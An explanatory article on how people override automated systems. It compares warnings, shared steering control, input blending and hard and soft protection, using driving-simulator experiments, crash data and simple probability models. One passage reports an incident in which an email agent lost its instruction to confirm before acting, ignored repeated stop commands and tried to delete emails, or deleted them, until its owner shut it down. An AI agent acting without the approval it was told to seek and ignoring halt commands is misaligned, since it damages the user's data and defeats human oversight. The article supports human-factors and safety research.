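# Human override of AI agents: advisory warnings versus automatic blending of control

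## Override and the ways a person and a machine share control

When a person and a machine control something together, an override is an action by which the person makes their own decision prevail over the machine's. A driver can override a lane alarm by holding course, and a pilot can override an autopilot by disconnecting it. Designers can leave the person this power in two broad ways. The machine can give an advisory warning, a signal by sight, sound or touch that leaves the command unchanged. Or software can continuously combine the person's commands with its own, without requesting approval, so that the vehicle or robot follows neither alone. Several other arrangements lie between these two and differ in control authority, which is how far the person or the machine can determine what the system does. Most of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from cars, aircraft and remotely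 operated robots, and engineers in those fields have argued over it since the 1970s.

### Four acts under one word

"Override" covers four acts, and a design can allow some of them while ruling out others. A person who ignores advice carries on, and the machine never controls anything. Overpowering a command means that the person's input prevails while the machine is acting. Switching the machine off ends its part in the task until somebody switches it on again. Reversing an action means restoring what was there before, after the machine has acted.

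European law makes much the same distinctions. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a human overseer must be able to do: decide against using the system, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. In the Act, "override" refers only to the second of these, though in everyday speech it covers all three.

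Using the term "override" so broadly hides differences between systems. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) describe a steering wheel that the machine holds too stiffly for the driver to turn. They point out that this is effectively automatic steering, though the driver may still be able to switch it off. A lane-keeping system that turns off whenever the driver uses the turn indicator is easy to override, but it then gives no support until the driver reactivates it. Anyone who claims that a user "can always override" a machine should therefore say what the user must do and how long they have to do it.

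Reversal matters much more with a software agent than in a car, where nobody can undo a collision. A software agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks through software tools. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, reported trouble with OpenClaw, an agent she had connected to her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting, in effect asking for approval prompts, which are requests that a person allow or refuse an action before it runs. By her account, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) summarises, the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, a step in which the software condenses a long conversation to fit the model's limited working memory. Repeated commands to stop had no effect. In a post that PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) reproduces, she wrote that she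 could not halt the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Her attempt to countermand the agent therefore failed, but switching it off worked. It is unclear how much harm the agent had done by then. According to the database, it tried to delete emails, whereas an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds. For any emails it did delete, the remaining form of override would be a rollback, which restores the state that existed before the action.

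### A lane change towards an unseen car

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slower car and begins to steer into the next lane, not noticing a faster car approaching from behind in that lane. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use this case to compare forms of assistance. Their machine monitors both the driver and the road. It infers that the driver intends to change lanes, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and checks whether the next lane is clear. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine can be wrong about both the driver's intention and the lane, which is much of the reason to let anyone overrule it.

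An advisory warning flashes a lamp, sounds a buzzer or vibrates the steering wheel, but leaves the steering entirely to the driver, who can override the warning by continuing to turn. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, concludes that the driver remains the final authority under such a system. He acknowledges that the warning may fail because the driver has too little time to react, is distracted, or dismisses the alarm after a reasonable but mistaken reading of what it meant.

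De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, do not count a warning as a way of sharing control, because the machine only makes a suggestion and the person must still decide and act. For machines that do act, they use a distinction that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew in 1978. Person and computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when they work on it at different times.

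In haptic shared control, the person and the machine both apply force to one control, and its position sets the command regardless of which of them moved it. A driver who starts to leave a lane feels the steering wheel push back towards it. The driver can override the machine by pushing harder, but only if the designer has kept its force below what the driver can apply. Ordinary lane-keeping guidance pulls towards the middle of the lane whether or not another car is near, so a driver moving into an empty lane has to fight it too. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, who had kept the force low for this reason. When obstacles forced drivers to leave the lane, those with guidance still worked harder and hit more obstacles than those steering unaided.

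In blending, also called input mixing, software combines the person's command with the machine's. A car needs steer-by-wire for this, an electronic link between steering wheel and road wheels that lets a computer alter the driver's command. *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form as a weighted sum, in which the person's command has a share between 0 and 1, called the arbitration weight, and the machine's command has the rest. With a weight of 0.3, if the driver turns the wheel 10 degrees towards the next lane and the machine's command is straight ahead, the road wheels respond as if to a turn of 3 degrees. The driver may feel nothing unusual at the steering wheel and notice only that the car is barely turning. To get the lane change they asked for, they would have to turn the wheel about 33 degrees, if the weight and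 the machine's command stayed the same.

In many robot systems, the machine's share of control grows with its confidence about what the user wants. Oh, Wu and colleagues (2020) observe in *Natural Gradient Shared Control* that users often lose control authority when that confidence is high. If the prediction is wrong, the user ends up fighting the assistance. Abbink and colleagues raise a related problem with a blended aircraft control that adds the pilot's stick movements to the autopilot's. They argue that it is hard for pilots to know when and how to disagree with an autopilot if they cannot make out its inputs. A safety filter is a narrower kind of automatic correction that changes a command only when it would lead to a defined failure. In the example, it would leave the driver's steering unchanged until the predicted path met the other car.

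In traded control, the person and the machine take turns having full control. A driver might take the wheel back from a self-steering car to change lanes, or the car might take over the steering from the driver for a few seconds of danger, much as automatic emergency braking takes over the brakes. The driver overrides the machine by taking back control, if the design permits it. The driver mainly perceives the handover, which a chime or display signals. A driver who misses it may make what human-factors researchers call a mode error, acting in a way that suits one mode while the system is in another.

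The distinction between soft and hard protection applies across these arrangements. Both terms describe a machine that acts against a manoeuvre it has classed as dangerous, but only soft protection lets the person overrule it. In *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh built a soft protection system for a driving simulator. When a car was in the driver's blind spot, the system raised the friction torque of the steering wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres and played a short sound so that the stiffness would not startle the driver. The road wheels still followed the steering wheel, so a driver who forced it round could change lanes, and the system then switched itself off.

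Under hard protection, the person cannot override the machine during an intervention. Inagaki (2018) describes two designs. The system can either lock the steering wheel or let it turn and cancel the effect, so that the car stays in its lane however the driver steers. Muslim and Itoh's simulator also used the second design. Sounds marked the start and end of the intervention, during which the driver controlled only the speed. Hard protection is a form of traded control in which the driver cannot ask for control back. It also conflicts with a guideline of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which Inagaki reports, that drivers should be able to override an assistance system while it is acting.

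Removing the driver's ability to override helped in Muslim and Itoh's experiments where the sensors covered the danger, but there was no sign of a benefit where they did not. In one experiment, with ten drivers to a group and four hazardous lane changes each, there were 27 collisions in 40 lane changes without assistance, 10 with the stiff steering wheel and none with the automatic steering. An earlier experiment included hazards that neither system could detect, and there the counts were 39 collisions in 96 for the stiff wheel and 43 in 96 for automatic steering. The groups were small, and the simulator hid the blind spot from the drivers by design, so these figures are poor estimates of what would happen on a road, though the pattern makes sense.

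Inagaki's 2018 essay describes a case in which the driver may know something the machine does not. A petrol tanker ahead brakes so suddenly that the driver cannot stop in time and swerves without considering the next lane. If hard protection stops the steering wheel from turning, or keeps the car going straight even when the wheel turns, the confused driver steers harder and may hit the tanker. Inagaki grants that hard protection would be effective if somebody could guarantee that the machine's judgement is never deficient or mistaken, but soft protection is meant for situations where nobody can guarantee this.

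### Two meanings of "haptic"

"Haptic" means conveyed by touch, and writers apply it both to a vibration that only informs and to a force that moves the control. If the driver does nothing, a vibration leaves the steering wheel where the driver is holding it, while a guiding force turns it and, if the driver's arms are relaxed, carries out the machine's command. Abbink and colleagues note that people can respond to such a force by staying relaxed, tensing their muscles against it or actively giving way, and that part of the response is reflex.

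An assessor therefore needs to ask different questions about a vibration and a force. Refusing a vibration takes no strength, so the assessor asks whether the driver felt it, understood it and had time to decide. For a force, the assessor asks how strong it is, whether the weakest likely driver can overcome it in the time available, and whether drivers know they are allowed to. Muslim and Itoh's friction falls somewhere between the two, since a stiff wheel resists being turned but does not steer the car by itself.

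Some cars on sale combine warnings with automatic steering. Honda's *Lane Change Collision Mitigation* page describes audible and visible warnings together with steering assistance that prompts the driver to abandon the lane change. According to Volvo Cars' *Steering assistance during collision risks from behind*, the car can help steer back into its lane even when the driver has signalled, while lights flash in the door mirrors and a sound plays. A driver might easily ignore the lights but still have to overcome the steering, so the possibility of override needs to be judged separately for the warnings and the steering.

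### Four guidelines for keeping the person in control

Abbink, Mulder and Boer condensed earlier advice on automation into four guidelines. The human operator should:

1. always remain in control, but be able to experience or initiate smooth shifts in how much the machine does;
2. receive continuous feedback about what the automation is doing and where its limits lie;
3. interact with the automation continuously;
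4. gain from it, in better performance, lower workload or both.

Abbink and colleagues trace these demands to two writers. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that designers should assume errors will occur, provide continual feedback, keep the machine interacting with its operators and allow for the worst situations. In 1997 Charles Billings, who worked on aviation, set out what he called human-centred automation, in which the human must be in control, actively involved and adequately informed, and human and automation must understand each other's intent. The demand for control comes from Billings, and those for feedback and interaction come from both. Neither list, as Abbink and colleagues summarise it, includes better performance or lower workload.

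Some designs meet the guidelines better than others. A warning leaves the driver in control but is silent most of the time, so it hardly provides continuous interaction. Blending can leave the person with little feedback about the machine's share, and hard protection suspends the person's control. Haptic shared control meets the guidelines best, but its advocates wrote them. They concede that studies have shown short-term benefits, mostly compared with manual control rather than other automation, and that few studies have examined long-term trust, overreliance and loss of skill. De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier review by one of them that found only meagre performance gains over manual driving.

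Inagaki and Sheridan disagree that the human should always remain in control, and hold that it depends on the context. People overlook things and react late, and final authority does not help a driver who has not seen the approaching car and so does not know there is a decision to make.

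## Choosing between a warning and an automatic action

If final authority is of little use to a driver who has overlooked a car, designers must decide when the machine should act as well as warn. The choice depends on four things: the time left before harm, how often the machine is right, how often people heed it or wrongly refuse it, and how much harm each kind of error does. The time left affects the other three. A driver with ten seconds can hear a warning, check the mirror and decide whether to believe it, but one second is probably too short for that, so the outcome then depends much more on whether the machine is right.

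### Inagaki and Sheridan's probability argument

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan accept that a machine that brakes or steers automatically does not fit this rule, but they use a simple probability model to argue that such a machine may still be indispensable.

Their first case is a driver who fails to brake when the car ahead slows sharply. The machine makes two checks. It classes the traffic situation as safe or unsafe, and if it is unsafe, it checks whether the driver is already braking. If the driver is not, the machine either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Both checks can go wrong. When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing about it, the chances of preventing an accident are:

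- **with a warning:** P(machine detects the danger) × P(machine detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver brakes in response to the warning)
- **with automatic braking:** P(machine detects the danger) × P(machine detects that the driver is not braking)

The two expressions differ only in the probability that the driver responds properly, which cannot exceed 1, so a warning can never prevent more accidents than automatic braking. In an invented example where the checks succeed 95% and 98% of the time and drivers respond properly to 60% of warnings, automatic braking prevents about 93% of the accidents and a warning prevents about 56%.

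The second case is the lane change towards an unseen car, where the machine checks the driver's intention first and then the next lane. Hard protection works whenever both checks succeed. A warning or soft protection also needs the driver to give up the manoeuvre, so hard protection is again at least as good as either. Whether soft protection is better than a warning depends on which leads more drivers to give it up, so the model does not settle that comparison.

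The same checks trigger every form of assistance, so in the model false interventions are as frequent as false warnings, but they can do more harm. A false warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, while false braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to hit the driver's. If the system is wrong about the next lane, hard protection prevents a proper lane change that soft protection would still allow. Inagaki and Sheridan also point out an odd advantage of steering protection. If the machine wrongly infers that a driver wants to change lanes, the driver would hear a needless warning but may never notice a change in the steering, which is silent and can be felt only by turning the wheel.

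### Testing the assumptions

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the machine's two checks fail independently. Real sensors may share a fault or a power supply, but the ranking does not depend on this assumption. Whatever the chance that both checks succeed, the chance that a warning works is that figure multiplied by the chance that the driver responds.

The assumption of perfect execution matters more. In the model, a machine that correctly decides to brake always prevents the accident. A real car on a wet road may detect the danger, brake at once and still hit the car ahead. If automatic steering or braking fails often enough, a warning could work better, since an alerted driver might avoid the accident another way.

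Using the same trigger for warnings and automatic action is also unrealistic, and separate triggers would probably strengthen the case for automatic action. A warning has to come early enough for a person to understand it and respond. Automatic braking does not have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait for more evidence, which should reduce false interventions. Inagaki and Sheridan recognise that the same delay would make a warning less effective.

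The model also does not account for drivers who become less careful because they expect the machine to save them. Inagaki reported in 2011 that automatic emergency braking in Japan was used at the time to reduce the damage from collisions rather than to avoid them, because regulators feared that drivers would stop paying attention. He doubts that many drivers would rely on an emergency system in this way, because they rarely see it work, have no time to do anything else useful in the few seconds it operates, and could not correct it if it failed. He is reasoning about what a sensible driver would do and offers no measurements to support his view.

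The largest gap is that Inagaki and Sheridan compare the consequences of false interventions without quantifying them. Their equations show that giving a person final authority leads to some accidents if people sometimes fail to heed the machine. That is enough to reject the rule that a person must have final authority in every situation, but choosing a design for a particular situation also requires knowing how much harm the machine's own mistakes cause.

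### An invented example with costs

Suppose that 90% of the dangers a machine flags are real and that an accident costs 100 units. People heed a warning in 60% of real dangers. Under soft protection, they wrongly overrule 15% of correct interventions and rightly overrule 80% of false ones. A false warning costs nothing. All these figures are invented, as is the cost of a false intervention that nobody corrects, F. The expected loss, which is the average cost per flagged danger over many repetitions, is then:

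- **Warning:** 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36
- **Soft protection:** 0.9 × 0.15 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.2 × F = 13.5 + 0.02F
- **Hard protection:** 0.1 × F

| Cost of an uncorrected false intervention (F) | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 36 | 13.7 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 33.5 | 100 |

If a false intervention has a cost of only 10, as when a driver misses one chance to overtake, letting people overrule the machine does more harm than good. It adds 13.5 in accident costs and saves only 0.8. If the cost is 1,000, hard protection is by far the worst choice. A false intervention has this kind of high cost in Inagaki's petrol tanker example, because the driver can avoid the tanker only by swerving.

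Hard protection has the lowest expected loss while F is below about 169, and soft protection has the lowest from there up to 1,125. Above that, a warning alone has the lowest. Better sensing moves these boundaries. When F is 1,000, for example, hard protection has the lowest expected loss once more than about 98% of flagged dangers are real.

If F stays at 1,000 but people have so little time that they heed 20% of warnings, wrongly overrule 5% of correct interventions and rightly overrule only 10% of false ones, the expected losses become 72 for a warning, 94.5 for soft protection and 100 for hard protection. The expected loss from soft protection is now close to that from hard protection because people rarely overrule false interventions. A designer who relies on human judgement to improve soft protection should therefore measure how often people correct a false intervention in the time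 they would really have.

The example favors warnings because it assumes that false ones do no harm, but people who hear many false warnings come to ignore the true ones as well. It also assumes that the values of an accident and of a false intervention are known, and for rare and serious harms those may be the hardest figures to obtain.

### The Tsukuba simulator experiments

Experiments are needed to learn how people respond to warnings and automatic actions. In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Nagai (2007) compared an auditory warning, automatic action and no assistance in a driving simulator at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. Both kinds of assistance prevented accidents. Drivers' acceptance of each depended on the situation, and they accepted actions the system started by itself as long as these could not take them by surprise.

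*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives collision counts for what is probably the same experiment. Ten students aged 21 to 24 drove at about 80 kilometres an hour on a simulated ring motorway. Every three seconds they had to answer a spoken arithmetic question, which was meant to make it harder for them to anticipate the traffic. In one scenario, a lane closure forced them to change lanes while a faster car was in their blind spot, and the automatic system cancelled their steering and kept them in lane. In another, a car cut in and then slowed abruptly behind a slower vehicle, and the automatic system braked. Each driver faced each scenario twice under each form of assistance.

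| Danger | Collisions without assistance | With a warning | With automatic action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lane change towards a hidden car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cuts in and slows | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In the lane change, automatic steering did no better than a warning, and the difference between one collision and three is too small to be meaningful. Drivers rated the two systems as equally effective but accepted automatic steering less, so Inagaki and Itoh preferred the warning. In the scenario where a car cut in, they preferred automatic braking because it had no collisions and drivers accepted it as well as the warning. But the only statistically significant difference in collisions in that scenario was between automatic braking and no assistance.

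All the drivers drove without assistance first, so practice may explain part of the improvement over that condition. Half then used the warning before the automatic system, and the other half used them in the reverse order, which makes the comparison between those two fairer. The three collisions under automatic steering fit poorly with the probability model, in which hard protection never fails if its sensing is free of errors. Either the system missed some dangers or cancelling the steering did not always keep the cars apart, but Inagaki and Itoh do not explain which.

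Looking back on these experiments, Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do but may resent one that stops them from doing what they want. Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, treats these as two kinds of authority. He sees no serious objection to the first but considers the second controversial. He has reservations about both ways of exercising the second, because hard protection can surprise the driver and soft protection lets a mistaken driver cancel correct help.

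*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared soft protection with an auditory warning when drivers had little information or time. Both helped, but the warning sometimes failed to keep the driver safe. Soft protection had the weakness Inagaki describes. Drivers who were unsure what was happening could draw the wrong conclusion and spoil its effect.

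*Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) compares an auditory warning, a heavier steering wheel (soft protection) and cancelled steering (hard protection) for drivers who start to change lanes towards a car in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, as it did in Muslim and Itoh's experiment with hazards that the sensors covered. This time drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two.

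That seems to conflict with the earlier finding that drivers disliked automatic steering in much the same situation. Drivers may object more to steering they do not understand than to briefly losing control, as the 2007 result about surprises suggests, but this is a guess. It would still be rash to reject hard protection because of a belief that drivers will never accept it.

The experiments provide much less evidence about how drivers cope with a machine that is wrong. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, the 2007 and 2008 experiments assumed a computer that makes no errors in reading the traffic or the driver. The results can therefore suggest how often people heed correct assistance, but not how often they overrule false interventions. Whether soft protection is worth having depends on that second rate, which was 80% in the invented example.

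### Warnings and automatic braking on the road

Crash records cover far more drivers than a simulator can. The newest large study to compare a forward-collision warning alone with automatic braking comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and the US government pool data. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues matched equipment data for 47 million vehicles with police reports from 13 states and identified 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes. Cars with only the warning ran into the vehicle ahead 16% less often than cars with neither system (95% confidence interval 13 to 20%). Cars with both the warning and automatic braking did so 49% less often (48 to 50%).

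In crashes that injured someone, the reductions were 19% and 53%. In serious and fatal crashes they were 21% and 42%, but the records contained so few of these that the warning's effect could have been zero.

If the figures for all crashes are taken at face value, adding automatic braking to a warning removes about 39% of the crashes that remain with the warning alone, since 51 is 39% less than 84. In Inagaki and Sheridan's model, the ratio of 16 to 49 would mean that drivers respond successfully to about a third of warnings. This estimate is very crude because it assumes that both groups of cars detect the same dangers and that braking always works.

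Several things confound the comparison. All the cars with automatic braking also had the warning, so the study measures what braking adds to a warning and cannot show how braking would perform alone. Manufacturers did not assign the equipment at random. Aukema and colleagues adjusted for the car's model and year, the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit and other factors, but people who buy better-equipped cars may still drive differently. Their analysis of these crashes also leaves out most other assistance features the cars may have. The records show what equipment a car left the factory with, but not whether it was switched on or activated before the crash.

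The study's measure of exposure is another difficulty. Nobody knew how far each car had travelled, so Aukema and colleagues compared how often cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. They used the second number as a proxy for time spent in traffic, assuming that the equipment does not affect it. But a car that brakes hard by itself might be hit from behind more often, which Inagaki and Sheridan list as a harm of false braking. If so, the method would count part of the harm from automatic braking as evidence of its success. Aukema and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether such cars are in more front-to-rear crashes. Only a large effect of this kind could explain the whole gap between 16% and 49%.

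Later PARTS studies are larger but do not repeat the comparison, because few newer cars have a warning without braking. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) again found a 49% reduction in crashes with automatic braking, ranging from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found a 55.3% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

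Automatic action adds much less when cars drift off the road. In the first of those 2025 studies, PARTS estimated that a lane-departure warning alone reduced such crashes by 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and that a warning plus lane keeping, which steers the car back, reduced them by 5%. Drivers can override lane keeping, and many may switch it off. Police reports do not record what the driver did, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how many of the remaining crashes followed an override. The reports also do not record how often a car intervened for no reason, unless a crash followed. The figures are good evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes that a warning does not, but they include almost no measure of the harm from false interventions.

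### Acting late and leaving an override

A designer can reduce that cost by having the system warn first and act only when the warning has failed or there is no time for one. Inagaki recommends layered assistance, in which the system helps the driver perceive the situation, gives an alert if the driver's behaviour does not fit it, and takes control if the mismatch continues or little time remains. The emergency braking systems he describes first tighten the seat belts and warn the driver, then brake if the driver is late to respond. This leaves the decision with the driver for as long as they can still act on it, and by the time the system intervenes, the driver is less likely to have a harmless reason for what they are doing.

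The automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014 compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It acts only when a crash is imminent, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling it up. The pilot can overrule the manoeuvre. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive towards the ground on purpose, so a system that acted earlier would often intervene unnecessarily, and pilots would have good reason to switch it off.

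The override does no harm when the pilot has lost consciousness under high acceleration, since an unconscious pilot cannot refuse the recovery. A pilot who is awake but disoriented might wrongly fight it, but the same override lets another pilot refuse a recovery based on a faulty map or position. Because the system acts so late, pilots have very little time to recognise such a fault, so the override probably protects against fewer errors than it appears to. Keeping false interventions rare therefore depends mainly on the late threshold.

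The choice also depends on who holds the override. Charles Billings, whose case for human-centred automation came from aviation, held that the user almost always has better information about the state of the world than the machine. Inagaki replies that this depends on the field, because a highly trained airline pilot should not be equated with an ordinary driver who has had no further instruction since passing a test. In terms of the invented example, trained pilots may overrule more of the false interventions and fewer of the correct ones than drivers would, which would justify soft protection in an aircraft even if hard protection were better for a car.

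## Designing warnings that people heed and can refuse

A warning must alert a driver who has missed something but be easy to ignore for one who knows better. Its designer decides what triggers it, how early it comes, whether the driver sees, hears or feels it, how it escalates, and how the driver can dismiss or disable it. The trigger takes priority because a clearer sound or stronger vibration cannot make up for warnings that are nearly always wrong.

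### Why most warnings of rare dangers are false

Suppose a warning system goes off in 95% of dangerous situations and 5% of safe ones, and one situation in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 situations, 100 are dangerous, and the system goes off in 95 of them. It also goes off in 4,995 of the 99,900 safe situations. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, signal real danger.

In general, if p is the share of situations that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

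p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate f applies to nearly all situations, so it affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the detection rate d does. Perfect detection would raise that share only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 16%, which still means about five false alarms for each real one.

If engineers only require a stronger reading before the same sensor triggers a warning, the system will also miss more dangers. How many more depends on the sensor. If readings from safe and dangerous situations follow bell curves of equal width, a common textbook assumption, detection falls from 95% to about 76%. To keep it at 95%, engineers need a better sensor or more time to watch the situation develop.

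| Design | False-alarm rate | Dangers detected, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Same sensor, stricter threshold | 0.5% | 76 | 500 | 13% |
| Better sensor or more time | 0.5% | 95 | 500 | 16% |

Collision warnings on the road show much the same pattern. *Large-Scale Field Test of Forward Collision Alert and Lane Departure Warning* (Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2016) draws on about a year of data from 1,958 owners of General Motors cars. Only about 19% of the imminent-collision alerts came as the car closed on a slowing or stopped vehicle, the two situations the report considers most important for preventing rear-end crashes. It classes another 2% as false because oncoming traffic set them off. In the rest, the vehicle ahead was moving more slowly or speeding up, or the sensor had lost it four seconds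 later, and drivers usually needed to do little or nothing. Many of these were nuisance alarms, in which the sensor is right about the traffic but the driver needs no help.

Drivers seem to distinguish alerts about a slowing vehicle from alerts in which the sensor then loses the vehicle. They did not brake within three seconds after 19% of the first kind and 81% of the second. Braking does not prove that they heeded the alert, since most would have braked for a slowing car anyway.

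A trigger can also depend on what the driver is doing. The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center describes a research programme, SAVE-IT, that adapted warnings to whether the driver was paying attention. This cut lane-departure alerts by at least 88% and collision alerts by 60 to 70%. The system relied on head tracking, which worked poorly when drivers kept glancing away from the road and back. These errors caused some unnecessary alerts and probably some late ones, which are the greater safety concern.

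A false alarm may do the most damage when it comes first. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 80 drivers each received three alerts that an emergency vehicle was approaching from behind, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the first real emergency vehicle by an average of 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for those whose first alert was true. By the third alert, every driver had received one true and one false alert, and the two groups' delays were similar, at 3.95 and 3.6 seconds. A designer might therefore set a higher threshold for warnings while a driver is new to a system, though the study did not test this.

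### How early to warn

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, measured part of the reaction time that drivers lose when a warning is delayed to gather more evidence. They showed dashcam clips to 46 drivers aged 18 to 25, who pressed a key as soon as they could tell whether a hazard was on the left or the right. When three beeps began half a second before the first visible sign of the hazard, drivers responded an average of 77 milliseconds after that sign, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beeps began at the same time as the sign.

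Delaying the warning by half a second therefore slowed drivers' answers by about 0.21 seconds, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 6 metres. The answers slowed by less than the delay, presumably because the drivers were also watching the road. Drivers still answered faster with beeps a tenth of a second after the first sign than with no beeps. The earliest beeps reduced accuracy by about three percentage points, but drivers were still right more than 90% of the time.

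Conditions in this experiment were favourable because every clip contained a hazard, so no beep was a false alarm, and because pressing a key is easier than steering. A car's camera could also hardly detect a hazard before its first visible sign, so the result for the earliest beeps suggests what a car might gain from information the driver cannot see, such as a radio signal from another vehicle.

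Drivers in the General Motors study could choose the timing of the warnings. The latest setting cut the median rate of imminent-collision alerts by about half, from 1.1 per 100 miles on the earliest setting to 0.54, but most drivers preferred the earliest. On average, drivers braked 0.11 seconds sooner with the earliest setting than with the warning off, when the system silently recorded where it would have warned them. In the two most important situations, the difference was only 0.07 seconds, or about 2 metres at 110 kilometres an hour. These averages exclude anyone who took more than three seconds to brake, for whom a warning may matter most.

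### Sound and touch in hazard warnings

Driving already occupies the eyes, which is a reason to deliver warnings by sound. Weibull and colleagues gave half their drivers a spoken message and showed the other half the same words on the instrument panel. Drivers who heard the message delayed an emergency vehicle by an average of 3.37 seconds, compared with 5.41 seconds for those who had to read it.

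Choosing between sound and touch is harder. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* reviews older experiments in which people reacted faster to a vibration than to a sound, both for lane departures and for rear-end collisions. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* describes touch as less effective, because the car's own vibration and thick clothing can dampen it. Both may be right, since a simulator seat may shake less than a car on a rough road. Tests of vibrating seats should therefore at least include rough roads and thick clothing. Sound has weaknesses too, because noisy passengers can drown it out and some drivers have impaired hearing.

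Vibration on one side of the body can also show direction, but designers have to decide whether it should point to the hazard or to the way out. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes a 2009 experiment by Straughn and colleagues, who attached a vibrator to each of the driver's upper arms. Early warnings worked best on the side opposite to the one the driver should steer towards, and late warnings worked best on the same side. Straughn and colleagues thought this was because drivers with enough time can look towards the hazard and decide what to do, while drivers with almost no time are helped by a signal on the side they should steer towards. A late cue of this kind is almost an instruction, so it leaves less room for a considered refusal.

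### Requests to take over are a different task

A takeover request is a prompt for someone who is not driving to start, because the automation is about to stop or cannot handle the situation. That person may be watching a film or talking, and has to turn to the road, understand what is happening and take the controls. Unlike a driver who ignores a hazard warning, someone who ignores a takeover request may leave the car with nobody in control. Because of these differences, reaction times measured for one kind of alert are a poor guide to reaction times for the other.

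Liu, Shangguan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Cognitive Workload and Driver Performance*, tested takeover requests on 27 people in a simulator, using sound, a vibrating steering wheel, or small air sacs that pressed against the hands. People reacted faster to sound combined with either form of touch than to sound or touch alone. Reaction speed did not differ significantly between the two forms of touch.

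Average scores on a standard workload questionnaire, where a higher score means a more demanding task, were 58.3 for sound alone, 45.6 for touch alone and 32.1 for both together. Average frustration was 9.3 out of 20 for touch alone and 4.8 for both, but Liu and colleagues reported no significant difference between the two, so this is weak evidence that adding sound makes touch less annoying. The drivers were also young, averaging 25.5 years old, and none used the signals for months, so the results don't show whether people would tire of them over time.

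Some drivers made mistakes when touch signals on the steering wheel indicated a direction. All of them changed lanes correctly when the signal was on the right, but when it was on the left, only 78% did so with vibration and 89% with air pressure. Some said that a vibration on one side felt as if the whole wheel were shaking. In a 2017 comparison that *Buzz Buzz* also describes, drivers touched the wheel and began to steer sooner after a static vibration in the seat than after a directional one. For a takeover request, a simple signal to look up may be better than one that drivers have to interpret.

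Some drivers need tactile warnings regardless of average reaction times. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026) describes a simulator seat with nine vibrating elements. One of its signals travels along the left or right side of the seat to indicate where another vehicle is approaching.

### Escalating, dismissing and disabling

A designer who worries about annoying drivers can start with a light and add sound or vibration only if the driver does not respond. Attentive drivers then seldom hear the sound. This delays the stronger warning by several seconds, which is acceptable for speeding but not for an imminent collision, where Weibull and colleagues would use several senses at once. Some drivers will not respond at any stage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, looked at 631 crashes in which cars had drifted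 out of their lane. According to its *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble*, 34% of the drivers were physically incapacitated. Only an automatic action could have helped most of those incapacitated drivers.

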